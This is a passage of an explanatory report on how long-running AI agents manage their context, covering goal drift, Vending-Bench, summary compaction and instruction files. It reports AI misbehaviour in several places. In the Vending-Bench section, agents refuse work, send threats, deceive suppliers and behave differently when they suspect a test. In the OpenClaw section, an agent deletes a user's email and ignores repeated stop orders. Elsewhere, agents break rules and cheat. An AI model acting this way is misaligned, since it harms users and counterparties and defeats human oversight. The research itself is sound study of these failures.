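The second part needed no more steps than before, and the inserted records contained none of the agent's own mistakes on the task, so the decline must come mainly from the added context. But that context looked exactly like the agent's own recent work, which made it easier to continue than blank space or essays would be. The researchers also moved the browser to the last page of the last inserted task, so these agents started on the wrong website. That could account for part of the drop, especially at 25,000 tokens.

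Coding agents show similar behaviour. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study in which agents in longer conversations increasingly reread files and repeated failed tool calls. Both add more repeated text to the context.

### A false belief that survived in the summary

An agent's mistake can last even when the harness regularly clears old text. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants tea, which does not exist in the original. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro's agent, playing the original, repeatedly decided that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

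*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, attributes the agent's false belief that it needed tea to the model's knowledge of other versions of the game. The belief therefore probably came from training, but the context helped to preserve it. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of the harness, which cleared the action history every 100 turns and kept a summary. If the summary includes the belief, clearing the old turns does not remove it.

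Google's report describes "context poisoning", in which false information gets into several parts of an agent's context, such as the goals and the summary, and may take a very long time to correct. In some cases, a Gemini agent playing Pokémon deliberately let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would send it back to a healing centre. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and criticised the agent's play, but its advice caused some of the agent's fixations.

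For a second playthrough, the developer told the agent to act as a new player and disregard what it knew about the game. This prevented several mistakes of the same kind, although it may also have kept the agent from using correct knowledge. These observations come from one game, without a controlled comparison, but they show that a shorter context does not protect an agent from a mistake in its summary.

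### How researchers measure goal drift

In the cases so far, agents mostly failed because they were confused about the facts or about which task was theirs. An agent can also gradually start working towards a different goal, which researchers call goal drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift is hard to catch during a run because it develops through actions that each look plausible.

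Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well an agent kept to its goal in a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each quarter, it received new stock prices and bought or sold shares. Shares that served one goal worked against the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

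The researchers then put pressure on the agent to change course. It received news about more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never a direct order to change its goal. The drift score compares this run with one without pressure:

drift = φ_baseline − φ_pressure

Here φ is the share of the available money that the agent invested in line with its goal. If it invested 80% that way without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero. A second score measures whether the agent failed to sell shares that no longer fitted its goal.

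All four models drifted under pressure when the instructions simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Scores fell sharply when the instructions told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other. The higher scores under the simpler instructions are hard to interpret, because a human manager told to maximise profits might reasonably take some account of a stakeholder's concerns about emissions unless the instructions ruled it out.

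In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal almost perfectly after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Across the models, agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

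Arike and colleagues also tested whether the drift came from the distance between the instructions and the decision. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long run of one repeated token, nearly all the models drifted much less. In another test, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random strings, because agents tended to continue the pattern, producing meaningless output instead of trading.

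The agent's past behaviour seems to influence it more than the number of tokens since its instructions. This effect resembles self-conditioning, except that the earlier profit-seeking trades were correct when the agent made them. Most of the correlations in the test with random strings were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

### Goal drift in newer models

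Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When explicitly told to maximise profits, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

Some of the newer models did drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already strayed from the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and usually made it worse, even though the standing instructions had not changed. Versions that reasoned before acting did better, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder test, GPT-4o mini first pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters, and only GPT-5.1 fully recovered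 every time.

Many of the other models seemed to identify the right goal. They invested new money correctly but did not sell the shares they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget, including shares it already held. When the researchers left out this explicit requirement, GPT-5-mini drifted too. The effects of an unclear instruction can therefore be mistaken for a weakness of the model.

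The researchers also changed the goal in the standing instructions after 15 quarters, without announcing it in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, which their earlier actions had followed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new one. This matters to builders who edit an agent's instructions mid-run, or let a strong model take over from a cheap one with the full history attached.

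In coding tasks, agents can drift from their goal by breaking instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 with instructions that conflicted with values such as privacy and security. The agents broke the instructions more often when the environment pressured them towards a safety-related value. Violations also rose with the number of steps, but much less consistently. Without such pressure, a long run may do little to change an agent's goal.

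### Running a business for a simulated year

Investment simulations provide a clear score but involve only a few kinds of decision. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a more varied job with simple steps. An agent started with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, restock the machine and set prices. Each run could last for 2,000 messages. The harness gave the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, but the agent could save and look up notes.

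Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average final worth over five runs was $2,218, while a person who did the task once reached $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing. Failures usually began when the agent assumed, on the morning a delivery was due, that the goods had already arrived. It got an error when it tried to restock, and could have recovered by waiting a few hours.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead concluded that the system had failed and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI, then refused to keep working, saying the business no longer existed. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent that thought a supplier had cheated it sent daily legal threats, eventually giving the supplier one second to pay.

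Backlund and Petersson examined whether long input caused these failures. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its history reached the 30,000-token limit, when its context was no longer growing. Across nine models, the day the history filled up was barely correlated with the day sales stopped (0.167). They conclude that growing input can't fully explain the failures. It may still contribute, since GPT-4o mini did worse when given more history.

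Agents also seem to have lost the task by rereading their own mistakes. In the run records, an agent would misread one event, write messages that treated the mistake as fact, and read those messages before its next action. After enough turns, its recent history contained little else. A few agents recovered, including one running Gemini 2.0 Flash that eventually noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again.

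Current models do much better. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, now uses a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, with a spread of $1,074. A single run ending near zero would have made the spread several times larger, so the collapses that were common in early 2025 seem to have become rare, at least for this model.

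Agents still have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Newer models do not always earn more than older ones. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5's $11,182.

In the same tests, all three newly tested models deceived suppliers while still pursuing their goal. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A score based only on the final bank balance doesn't penalise this behaviour, although a real business owner would probably want to know about it.

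Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in Andon Labs' benchmark, in which agents run a vending machine for a year, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The agent suspected throughout the year that it was in a test, and recalled details from the paper that describes the benchmark. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. Its low score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real business, where it would have less reason to suspect that its suppliers and customers were fake.

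## Pruning, masking and summarising the context

A long run can outgrow the model's context window, and every extra token costs money and may lower accuracy. Most harnesses therefore shorten the context during the run. But shortening it can do harm, as it probably did in Mittal's compressed condition, where the agents lost a record of work they still needed.

Suppose that repairing the date function turns out to be hard. After 60 turns, the agent's context holds about 150,000 tokens:

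| Part of the run | What it contains | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, the request to fix the function without changing the tests | 5,000 |
| Turns 1–15 | The contents of eight files | 60,000 |
| Turns 16–35 | A failed attempt to replace the calendar library, which the agent then reversed | 50,000 |
| Turns 36–60 | The current repair, with one test still failing | 35,000 |

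### Dropping old turns

The simplest method is to delete the oldest turns. If the harness keeps only the last 25, the model's next input contains its standing instructions, turns 36 to 60 and, if the harness exempts it from deletion, the developer's request. This input is about 40,000 tokens long and omits the failed attempt to replace the calendar library, so the model may try that again.

Agents sometimes need details from many steps earlier. *CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to pay seven coworkers $20 each. The agent looked up the coworkers at step 9, then had to top up its balance, and needed their account identifiers at step 33. A harness that kept only the last five steps would have deleted the identifiers long before then.

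The effect of shortening an agent's history depends on the model and the task. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across everyday apps, keeping five steps instead of the full history lowered the success rate of the open model Qwen3.8-27B from 65.5% to 53.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 did about the same either way (43.5% with the full history and 42.9% with five steps). Of 40 customer-support tasks, Qwen completed 35 with five steps and 32 with the full history.

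### Masking old tool results

Masking keeps the record of every action and replaces old tool results with a short placeholder. The context still shows that the model opened `dates.py` on turn 4 and ran the tests on turn 30, but not what the file contained or what the tests printed. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested a version that keeps the newest 40,000 tokens of tool results and clears older ones if doing so frees at least 20,000 tokens. In the example, this would remove most of the text from turns 1 to 35. Masking takes little compute because it needs no extra call to a model.

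In 2025, Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking with summaries, using a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. According to Salle and colleagues, masking matched the success rate of summaries at a lower cost. The runs were much shorter than those Salle and colleagues studied, and both methods kept the original request in the context, so neither could lose the user's rules. Masking probably suits coding agents because they can reopen files.

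An old copy of a file may also be out of date. Once the agent has edited `dates.py`, an edit that tries to replace a line from the turn 4 copy will fail. Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *CORVUS* that 26% of Claude Sonnet 4's file reads in one set of coding tasks repeated an earlier read, each adding another copy to the context. Their harness keeps one copy of each file and updates it before every turn. This reduced average input by 9% to 50% across four models, while success rates stayed about the same.

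### Compaction at a token limit

Compaction replaces the earlier part of a trajectory with a summary. Many harnesses start it when the context reaches 90% to 95% of the window. The harness asks the model to summarise its work, then opens a fresh context containing the standing instructions, the summary and an instruction to continue. In the example, 150,000 tokens might shrink to 6,000, with a summary like this one:

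> The task is to fix the leap-year bug in `dates.py`. The fault is in `days_in_month`. Replacing the calendar library broke time-zone parsing, so the old code is back. The test for the year 1900 still fails, and the next step is to fix century years.

The agent could continue from this quite well. However, the summary leaves out the developer's instruction not to change the tests.

A summary can also contain things that never happened. After compaction, the model cannot tell which lines came from a tool's output and which the summariser inferred. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29, the agent was carrying out a specific line of the summary. The paper proposes having a model check every line against the original history and delete unsupported ones.

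Salle and colleagues tested compaction on long tasks such as replicating machine-learning papers and rebuilding a program without its source code. They varied the token limit between 160,000 and 380,000. Agents running GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest limit, while no model averaged more than two at the highest. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, but GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on paper replication at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more.

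None of the alternatives tested, including masking, beat a plain summary written by the model doing the task. Some were worse for particular models. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on paper replication fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while Opus 4.6 showed no clear change. The test used three papers with two runs each, so it could easily have missed smaller effects.

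Salle and colleagues think their benchmarks make compaction look safer than it is. In these benchmarks, the goal never changes and the agent's work is saved on disk, so after a compaction the agent can recover most of what it needs by reading its own files. An instruction that a user typed into a chat may not be saved anywhere else, so compaction could lose it.

### Choosing when to compact

A token limit can trigger summarising regardless of what the agent is doing. In the example, this happens in the middle of a repair. Turn 35 would have been a better time to summarise, because the agent had just abandoned the calendar library and could have described everything up to that point in a few sentences.

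Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, let the agent choose the moment. At regular intervals, the harness asks the model to work through a checklist. The model should compact if it has just settled a part of the problem, and carry on if it is in the middle of one or stuck. It has to support its answer with quotations from its own trajectory. The researchers compared this with simpler policies on three sets of web-search questions. These are the average scores, in percent:

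| Policy | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 36.6 | 54.6 | 48.9 |
| Delete everything at 30% of the window | 38.2 | 57.5 | 52.1 |
| Keep only the last three turns at 30% | 41.2 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Summarise at 30% | 41.5 | 59.3 | 54.7 |
| Summarise when the checklist allows it | 46.4 | 63.9 | 59.2 |

Summarising at a fixed limit was no better than keeping the last three turns. Timing the summaries better added four or five points. With the checklist removed and the timing left to the model, GLM-4.7-Flash's score dropped to 41.0%, about the same as with a fixed limit.

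Even deleting the whole history gave better results than keeping it. This is weaker evidence that old text harms performance than it seems, because an agent that kept everything had to stop when its context window was full.

Badly timed summaries can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In a test on competition mathematics, the small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer 2,495 times after a summary, and 1,009 of those changes were from right to wrong. If the harness had skipped every summary when the current answer was right, accuracy would have been 52.9% instead of 41.4%. A harness can't know during a real task whether the current answer is right, but the difference suggests how much better timing might improve accuracy.

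Li, Zhang and colleagues tested only open models, and suggest that frontier models may recognise the right moment without a checklist. A later experiment gives reason to doubt this. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked agents questions about whole books and gave them a tool for writing notes. An agent kept only these notes when it started a new context window. GPT-5.5 never used the tool on a test set of 337 questions, although its standing instructions described it. It answered 13.1% of the questions correctly in this harness and 56.7% with the book in its context. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, improved from 36.9% to 67.8% after training in the same harness. GPT-5.5 might do better with a more familiar tool or a larger window, so its low score is weak evidence about its abilities in an ordinary harness. Still, a builder can't assume that a strong model will save its progress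 just because it has a tool for it.

### Folding a finished subtask

Folding summarises one finished piece of work and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, one line could replace turns 16 to 35: "Tried replacing the calendar library; it broke time-zone parsing; restored the old code." The context would then contain the eight files, that line and the whole current repair, about 100,000 tokens in all. Salle and colleagues describe a 2025 design called Context-Folding, in which the agent opens a branch for each subtask and folds it into a summary when the subtask ends.

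Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-GC*, use "fold" for a different operation that loses nothing. Their harness, developed at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, gives every user request and tool result a label. A separate model call then proposes what to do with each labelled item:

- Fold: move the exact text to storage and leave a pointer to it.
- Mask: keep the beginning and end of a repetitive result and cut the middle.
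- Prune: delete the item, with no guarantee of getting it back.

For the date function, the harness might fold the file contents, mask the long test logs and prune the error messages from the calendar library. It first tries these edits on a copy of the context, rejects any that are invalid, and applies the rest between turns.

Editing the context has a hidden cost. Model providers store the text they have already processed and charge less to reuse it, but this works only as long as the earlier text stays the same. Hao and colleagues therefore estimate the benefit of an edit as

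benefit ≈ N × (C − C′) − L_cache − L_GC

Here N is the number of remaining model calls, C and C′ are the input costs per call before and after the edit, L_cache is the cost of reprocessing the changed text, and L_GC is the cost of planning the edit. With 20 calls left and a saving of 2 cents on each, the edit is worthwhile only if L_cache and L_GC total less than 40 cents.

In a test on 33 difficult sessions from real use, Self-GC removed 43.95% of the tokens. In 84.85% of the sessions, GPT-5.5 judged that the shortened context still held the addresses, file paths and values that the rest of the session needed. Simple rules, such as dropping the oldest turns or deleting old tool results, removed 62% to 70% of the tokens but kept the needed details in only 54.55% to 69.70% of sessions.

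Self-GC left enough information in 28 of 33 sessions, compared with 18 to 23 for the rules, but the margins of error overlap. The rules also cut much more than Self-GC, and might have done as well if they had stopped at 44%. Results were similar in a set of 332 sessions, where Self-GC left enough in 91% to 95% after cutting 31% to 34% of the tokens, compared with 78% to 87% for rules that cut 40% to 48%. Nobody reran the sessions with the shorter contexts, so these figures measure whether the information was still there, not whether the agent would have succeeded.

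In the larger set, deleting old tool results was the most harmful rule, although clearing them had worked well for Lindenbauer's coding agent. Many of the sessions involved web pages and generated documents. Recovering a value from a page visited an hour ago may be harder for an agent than reopening a file.

### Separate context managers

A separate model can edit the agent's context before each turn, so the agent doesn't have to manage it. In the example, this model might delete six of the eight files, keep the exact lines of `days_in_month`, and add a short list with the goal, the rule about the tests, the failed attempt and the failing test. The agent would then see perhaps 7,000 tokens.

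In CarryOn, the agent updates a very short note on what it has done and what comes next, while a small trained model picks fragments of earlier tool results that seem relevant to the next action. The model chooses again at every step, so it can bring back a fragment it left out earlier, which happened in 40% of runs.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested CarryOn with three models on three benchmarks. It completed 75.7% of tasks on average, compared with 62.4% for the full history and 69.0% for the best alternative, a trained pruning model named SWE-Pruner. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers trained a new selector for every benchmark, so results on a new kind of task will probably be weaker.

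The agent's short note seems to account for more of the gain than the trained selector does. Removing the note lowered Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on AppWorld from 79.8% to 66.1%. Replacing the selector with a rule that filled the same space with the most recent fragments lowered it only to 76.2%, a difference of six tasks out of 168.

### How much detail an agent can use

Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, asked whether different agents need different amounts of context. Their system, AdaCoM, uses a small model that can rewrite, merge or delete any message before the agent's next turn. They trained a separate copy for each of four agents, mainly by rewarding it when the agent answered correctly. The agents themselves did not change. For comparison, they also trained managers that could only summarise. The table gives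 the percentage of web-search questions each agent answered correctly, and the average size of the context that AdaCoM left it:

| Agent | No manager | Summary after every step | AdaCoM | Tokens AdaCoM kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 7,000 |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8 | 32.2 | 36.7 | 5,200 |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.6 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 3,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 26.2 | 1,900 |

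AdaCoM learned to keep more text for agents that performed better without a context manager. It let raw tool results build up for GLM and Qwen, compressing them occasionally, but compressed at almost every turn for Kimi and DeepSeek. Constant summarising helped the two weaker agents a great deal but made GLM worse.

Yi and colleagues describe a fidelity–reliability trade-off, in which a fuller record preserves exact details but the agent reasons less reliably once the record passes a certain length. A stronger agent stays reliable up to a greater length, so it gains less from compression and loses more.

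The finding is plausible but rests on four agents, and two rankings of four would match by chance one time in 24. Yi and colleagues ranked the agents by their scores with an unmanaged context, so "weaker" means only that an agent scored lower in that setting. Kimi did badly there partly because 42.6% of its tool calls were repetitive, and with a manager it did about as well as Qwen. The ranking may therefore reflect how well each agent copes with a long context more than its general ability.

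Salle and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their weakest model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did worse when it compacted more often. But that model wrote its own summaries, whereas Yi and colleagues trained a manager to write them. Without that training, agents did slightly worse on average with the manager than without one. Weaker agents may need a shorter context but also be worse at shortening it themselves.

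Developers may not need to train a separate manager for each agent. Managers trained for one agent improved another agent's scores in 23 of 28 combinations, and usually worked best when the two agents had similar scores. Yi and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, partly because they suspected that such a small manager would lose details those models could use.

### How compaction deletes a rule

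The sample summary of the date-function repair kept the goal, the fault and the next step, but left out the rule about the tests. Salle and colleagues suspect that such omissions are common because a model writing a summary mainly includes what it needs to continue. The agent can continue without the rule, but it may not do so in the way the user wanted. With one test still failing, it could easily finish by editing that test.

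In one of their benchmarks, the agent must rebuild a program under three rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of these rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, even though the harness explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The losses build up because the model writes each summary from the previous one, and nothing restores a missing rule. Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

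The researchers also examined 44 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users gave 269 instructions in these sessions, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 17% of rules survived summarising on average in a difficult test. The researchers inserted an invented rule into a history of about 100,000 tokens, often stitched together from separate conversations, and used mostly small open models to summarise it. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the kind of history. When the test used 126 rules that people had written in software bug reports, no method kept more than 29%.

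A current coding agent probably keeps closer to 81% of its rules than 17% when its context is summarised. That may still not be enough over a long run, because if every summary lost a fifth of the remaining rules, only about a third would be left after five summaries.

Several things affect whether a rule stays in:

- Length of the history. In one set of histories, the summarisers that Wang and colleagues tested kept about 90% of rules when the input was 10,000 tokens, and far fewer at 100,000.
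- Position and wording. Rules near the end usually did better. Calling a rule an important constraint raised one summariser's rate from 24% to 38%.
- Length of the summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that 88% of rules remained in summaries of up to 300 words, and 23% in summaries of up to 15.
- The method. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested LLMLingua-2, a small model that shortens text by deleting words. It kept 55% of the rules when it cut the text to half its length and 2% when it cut it to a tenth. A method that recognised rules and protected them kept 100% and 80%.

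### What agents do when a rule is gone

Chen tested whether agents still follow rules after their context is compacted. Seven models were given rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then did unrelated work before being asked for the forbidden action. No model broke a rule while it was visible. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

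The missing rule seems to cause the violations. In a sample of 81 compacted runs, agents broke none of the rules that the summary kept and 40% of those it dropped. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when its summary lacked it, and in none when Chen added it back by hand. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly reports that agents never overstepped their limits when the compacted context included them, but did so in 87% of cases when it didn't.

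GLM-5.1's low rate of rule-breaking came from its summaries. It broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore make an agent less safe without changing the agent itself.

Compaction increased violations most for ordinary company rules, such as a spending limit, where they rose by 50 percentage points. They rose by only 6 points for things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Without the spending rule in its context, a model has no reason to think that a $150 purchase needs approval.

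These experiments make violations more likely than they would be in most real work. Chen's histories were only a few thousand tokens long, the summaries were very short, and every run ended with a request to break the rule. Violations can also start before a rule is lost from the context. In Salle and colleagues' program-rebuilding runs, the agents that cheated started before the first compaction.

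### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, access to her email. In posts reproduced by the developer Simon Willison, Yue writes that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote.

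The agent started deleting messages. Screenshots show that Yue told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. and that it continued. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Yue had to run to the computer and that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it tried to delete emails.

Yue herself gave this explanation. A lost instruction would explain the first deletions, but not why the agent didn't stop when she told it to.

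Wang and colleagues recreated the situation to see whether compaction could have this effect. Their agent, running the open model gpt-oss-120b, was told to suggest deletions from an inbox and wait for approval. The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then told the agent to continue, without approving anything. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. The summary dropped the instruction to wait for approval in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction.

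Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. But users rarely know that a compaction has just happened, so it is safer to keep such rules where the summariser cannot remove them. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of rules by copying them into a separate list and attaching it to every summary. Chen found that compaction increased violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message, but did not increase them when the same rule was in the standing instructions, which the harness carried over unchanged.

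## Keeping instructions and progress outside the context

Rules are not the only information worth protecting from compaction. Builders also store the agent's progress, and material it needs only occasionally, outside the context. They mainly use four methods:

| Method | What it stores | Who can change it | When the model reads it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task record | The goal, the prohibitions and the conditions for finishing | The user or builder | Before every action, because the harness inserts it | It lacks a rule, or nobody updates it when the user's wishes change |
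| Progress file | Finished items, failed attempts and open problems | The agent | At the start of each context window, and when the agent reopens it | The agent writes something false, or forgets to write |
| Retrieval on demand | Files, old results and facts from earlier sessions | The agent, other agents or people | When the agent or the harness searches for it | The search misses it or returns an outdated version |
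| Sub-agent | Its own searches and file contents, in a separate context | The sub-agent | The main agent reads only the final result | The result omits something the main agent needed |

### One task over three context windows

Suppose the developer now wants the date module to handle every date from the year 1600, which means fixing leap years, century years, time zones and week numbers. The developer forbids changes to the tests and new dependencies. The agent needs three context windows for this. Whenever one is full, the harness opens a new one containing the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and a file. After the first window, the file looks like this:

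```
TASK RECORD (only the developer edits this)
Goal: the date module handles all dates from 1600 onwards
Do not change anything in tests/ or fixtures/
Do not add dependencies
Finished when: the full test suite passes

PROGRESS (the agent updates these lines)
[passing] leap years     fixed in days_in_month
[failing] century years  1900 still counts as a leap year
[failing] time zones     not started
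[failing] week numbers   not started

NOTES (the agent adds lines and never deletes them)
Window 1: replacing the calendar library broke time-zone
          parsing; restored the old code
Window 1: leave parse_offset alone, the billing module imports it
```

The harness keeps the master copy of the task record, so neither the agent nor a summariser can alter it. The record lists `fixtures/` by name, so the model doesn't have to infer that the rule covers it.

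In the second window, the agent reads the file, runs the tests and fixes century years. The note about the calendar library keeps it from trying that again. It starts on time zones but runs out of room. By then it has updated two progress lines and added a note:

```
[passing] century years  fixed in is_leap
[failing] time zones     offsets such as +05:45 lose their minutes

Window 2: parse_offset rounds to whole hours; tried a workaround
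          in format_date, two tests still fail
```

Before the third context window opens, a colleague rewrites the billing module, which no longer imports `parse_offset`. The warning about that function is now out of date, and an agent that trusts it will write another workaround instead of making the correct repair. If the agent searches the repository first, it will find that the import is gone, correct the rounding, and go on to week numbers. It can check the warning only because the note gives the reason for it.

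Models often skip such checks. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested models that inherited six memories and could verify only some of them. The models frequently relied on a constraint that a newer record had withdrawn. A rule for choosing which memories to verify restored accurate decisions.

### Instruction files in code repositories

More than 60,000 open-source repositories contain an instruction file for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The harness loads it at the start of a session, so it works much like a task record. It typically holds an overview of the code, the commands for building and testing, and the project's conventions.

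*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study led from ETH Zurich, tested whether these files help. The researchers ran four coding agents, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had written an instruction file.

| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Average change in success | Change in cost |
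|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 300, popular repositories | −0.5% | +20% |
| A model | 138, lesser-known repositories | −2% | +23% |
| The developers | 138, lesser-known repositories | +2.4% | up to +19% |

Model-written files lowered success in five of the eight combinations of agent and task set, so they may make some agents worse. But none of the average changes in success is statistically distinguishable from zero. Success was significantly higher with developers' files than with model-written ones (p = 0.038), and the extra cost of model-written files is very unlikely to be due to chance.

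The agents followed the files closely. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the cost. The overviews didn't help them find the right code. Agents took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file with an overview as without one.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result from 288 runs with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 went from 58.8% to 56.9%. Khatri then read the runs that had nearly succeeded. In one, the agent had built a complete code optimisation but introduced a bug that no fact about the repository would have prevented. The study is small, and Khatri estimates that it would take 120 to 200 tasks to detect a ten-point effect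 reliably.

One line in one of Khatri's files, a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, does seem to have helped. With the file in its context, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. The result comes from only five tasks, and GPT-5.5 showed no such gain.

The files most likely to help are therefore short, written by a person, and limited to what an agent needs but can't easily find in the code or its documentation. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend much the same. For example, the file should mention a slow test suite or an unusual build command, but it doesn't need to describe the folder structure.

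Both studies measured success by whether the code passed tests. An agent could add a forbidden dependency and still pass, so this measure misses much of the value of prohibitions. Chen's compaction experiment is better evidence on prohibitions.

Stronger models may need fewer rules about how to work. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* recommends relying on the model's judgement where Claude Code once had strict instructions, such as those about code comments. A good model can infer a commenting style from the surrounding code, but it has to be told if a developer doesn't want new dependencies.

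### Anthropic's harnesses for long projects

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes two problems that compaction did not prevent when Claude Opus 4.5 worked across many context windows on a request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". First, the agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what the half-written code was for. Second, later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that several features worked, and declare the job done.

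In Anthropic's solution, the first session gets a special prompt. This "initializer" session expands the request into a list of more than 200 features, each with test steps and marked as failing. It also writes a script that sets up the environment, starts a progress log and makes the first git commit. Every later session reads the log and the git history, makes incremental progress, updates the log and leaves the code in a clean state.

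The feature list is a task record that the agent may edit only in part. According to the training company JR Academy, sessions may change whether a feature is marked as passing but may not remove or reword it. The conference organiser AI Engineer reports that the team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON. A session therefore can't redefine "finished" in order to stop early without breaking an explicit rule.

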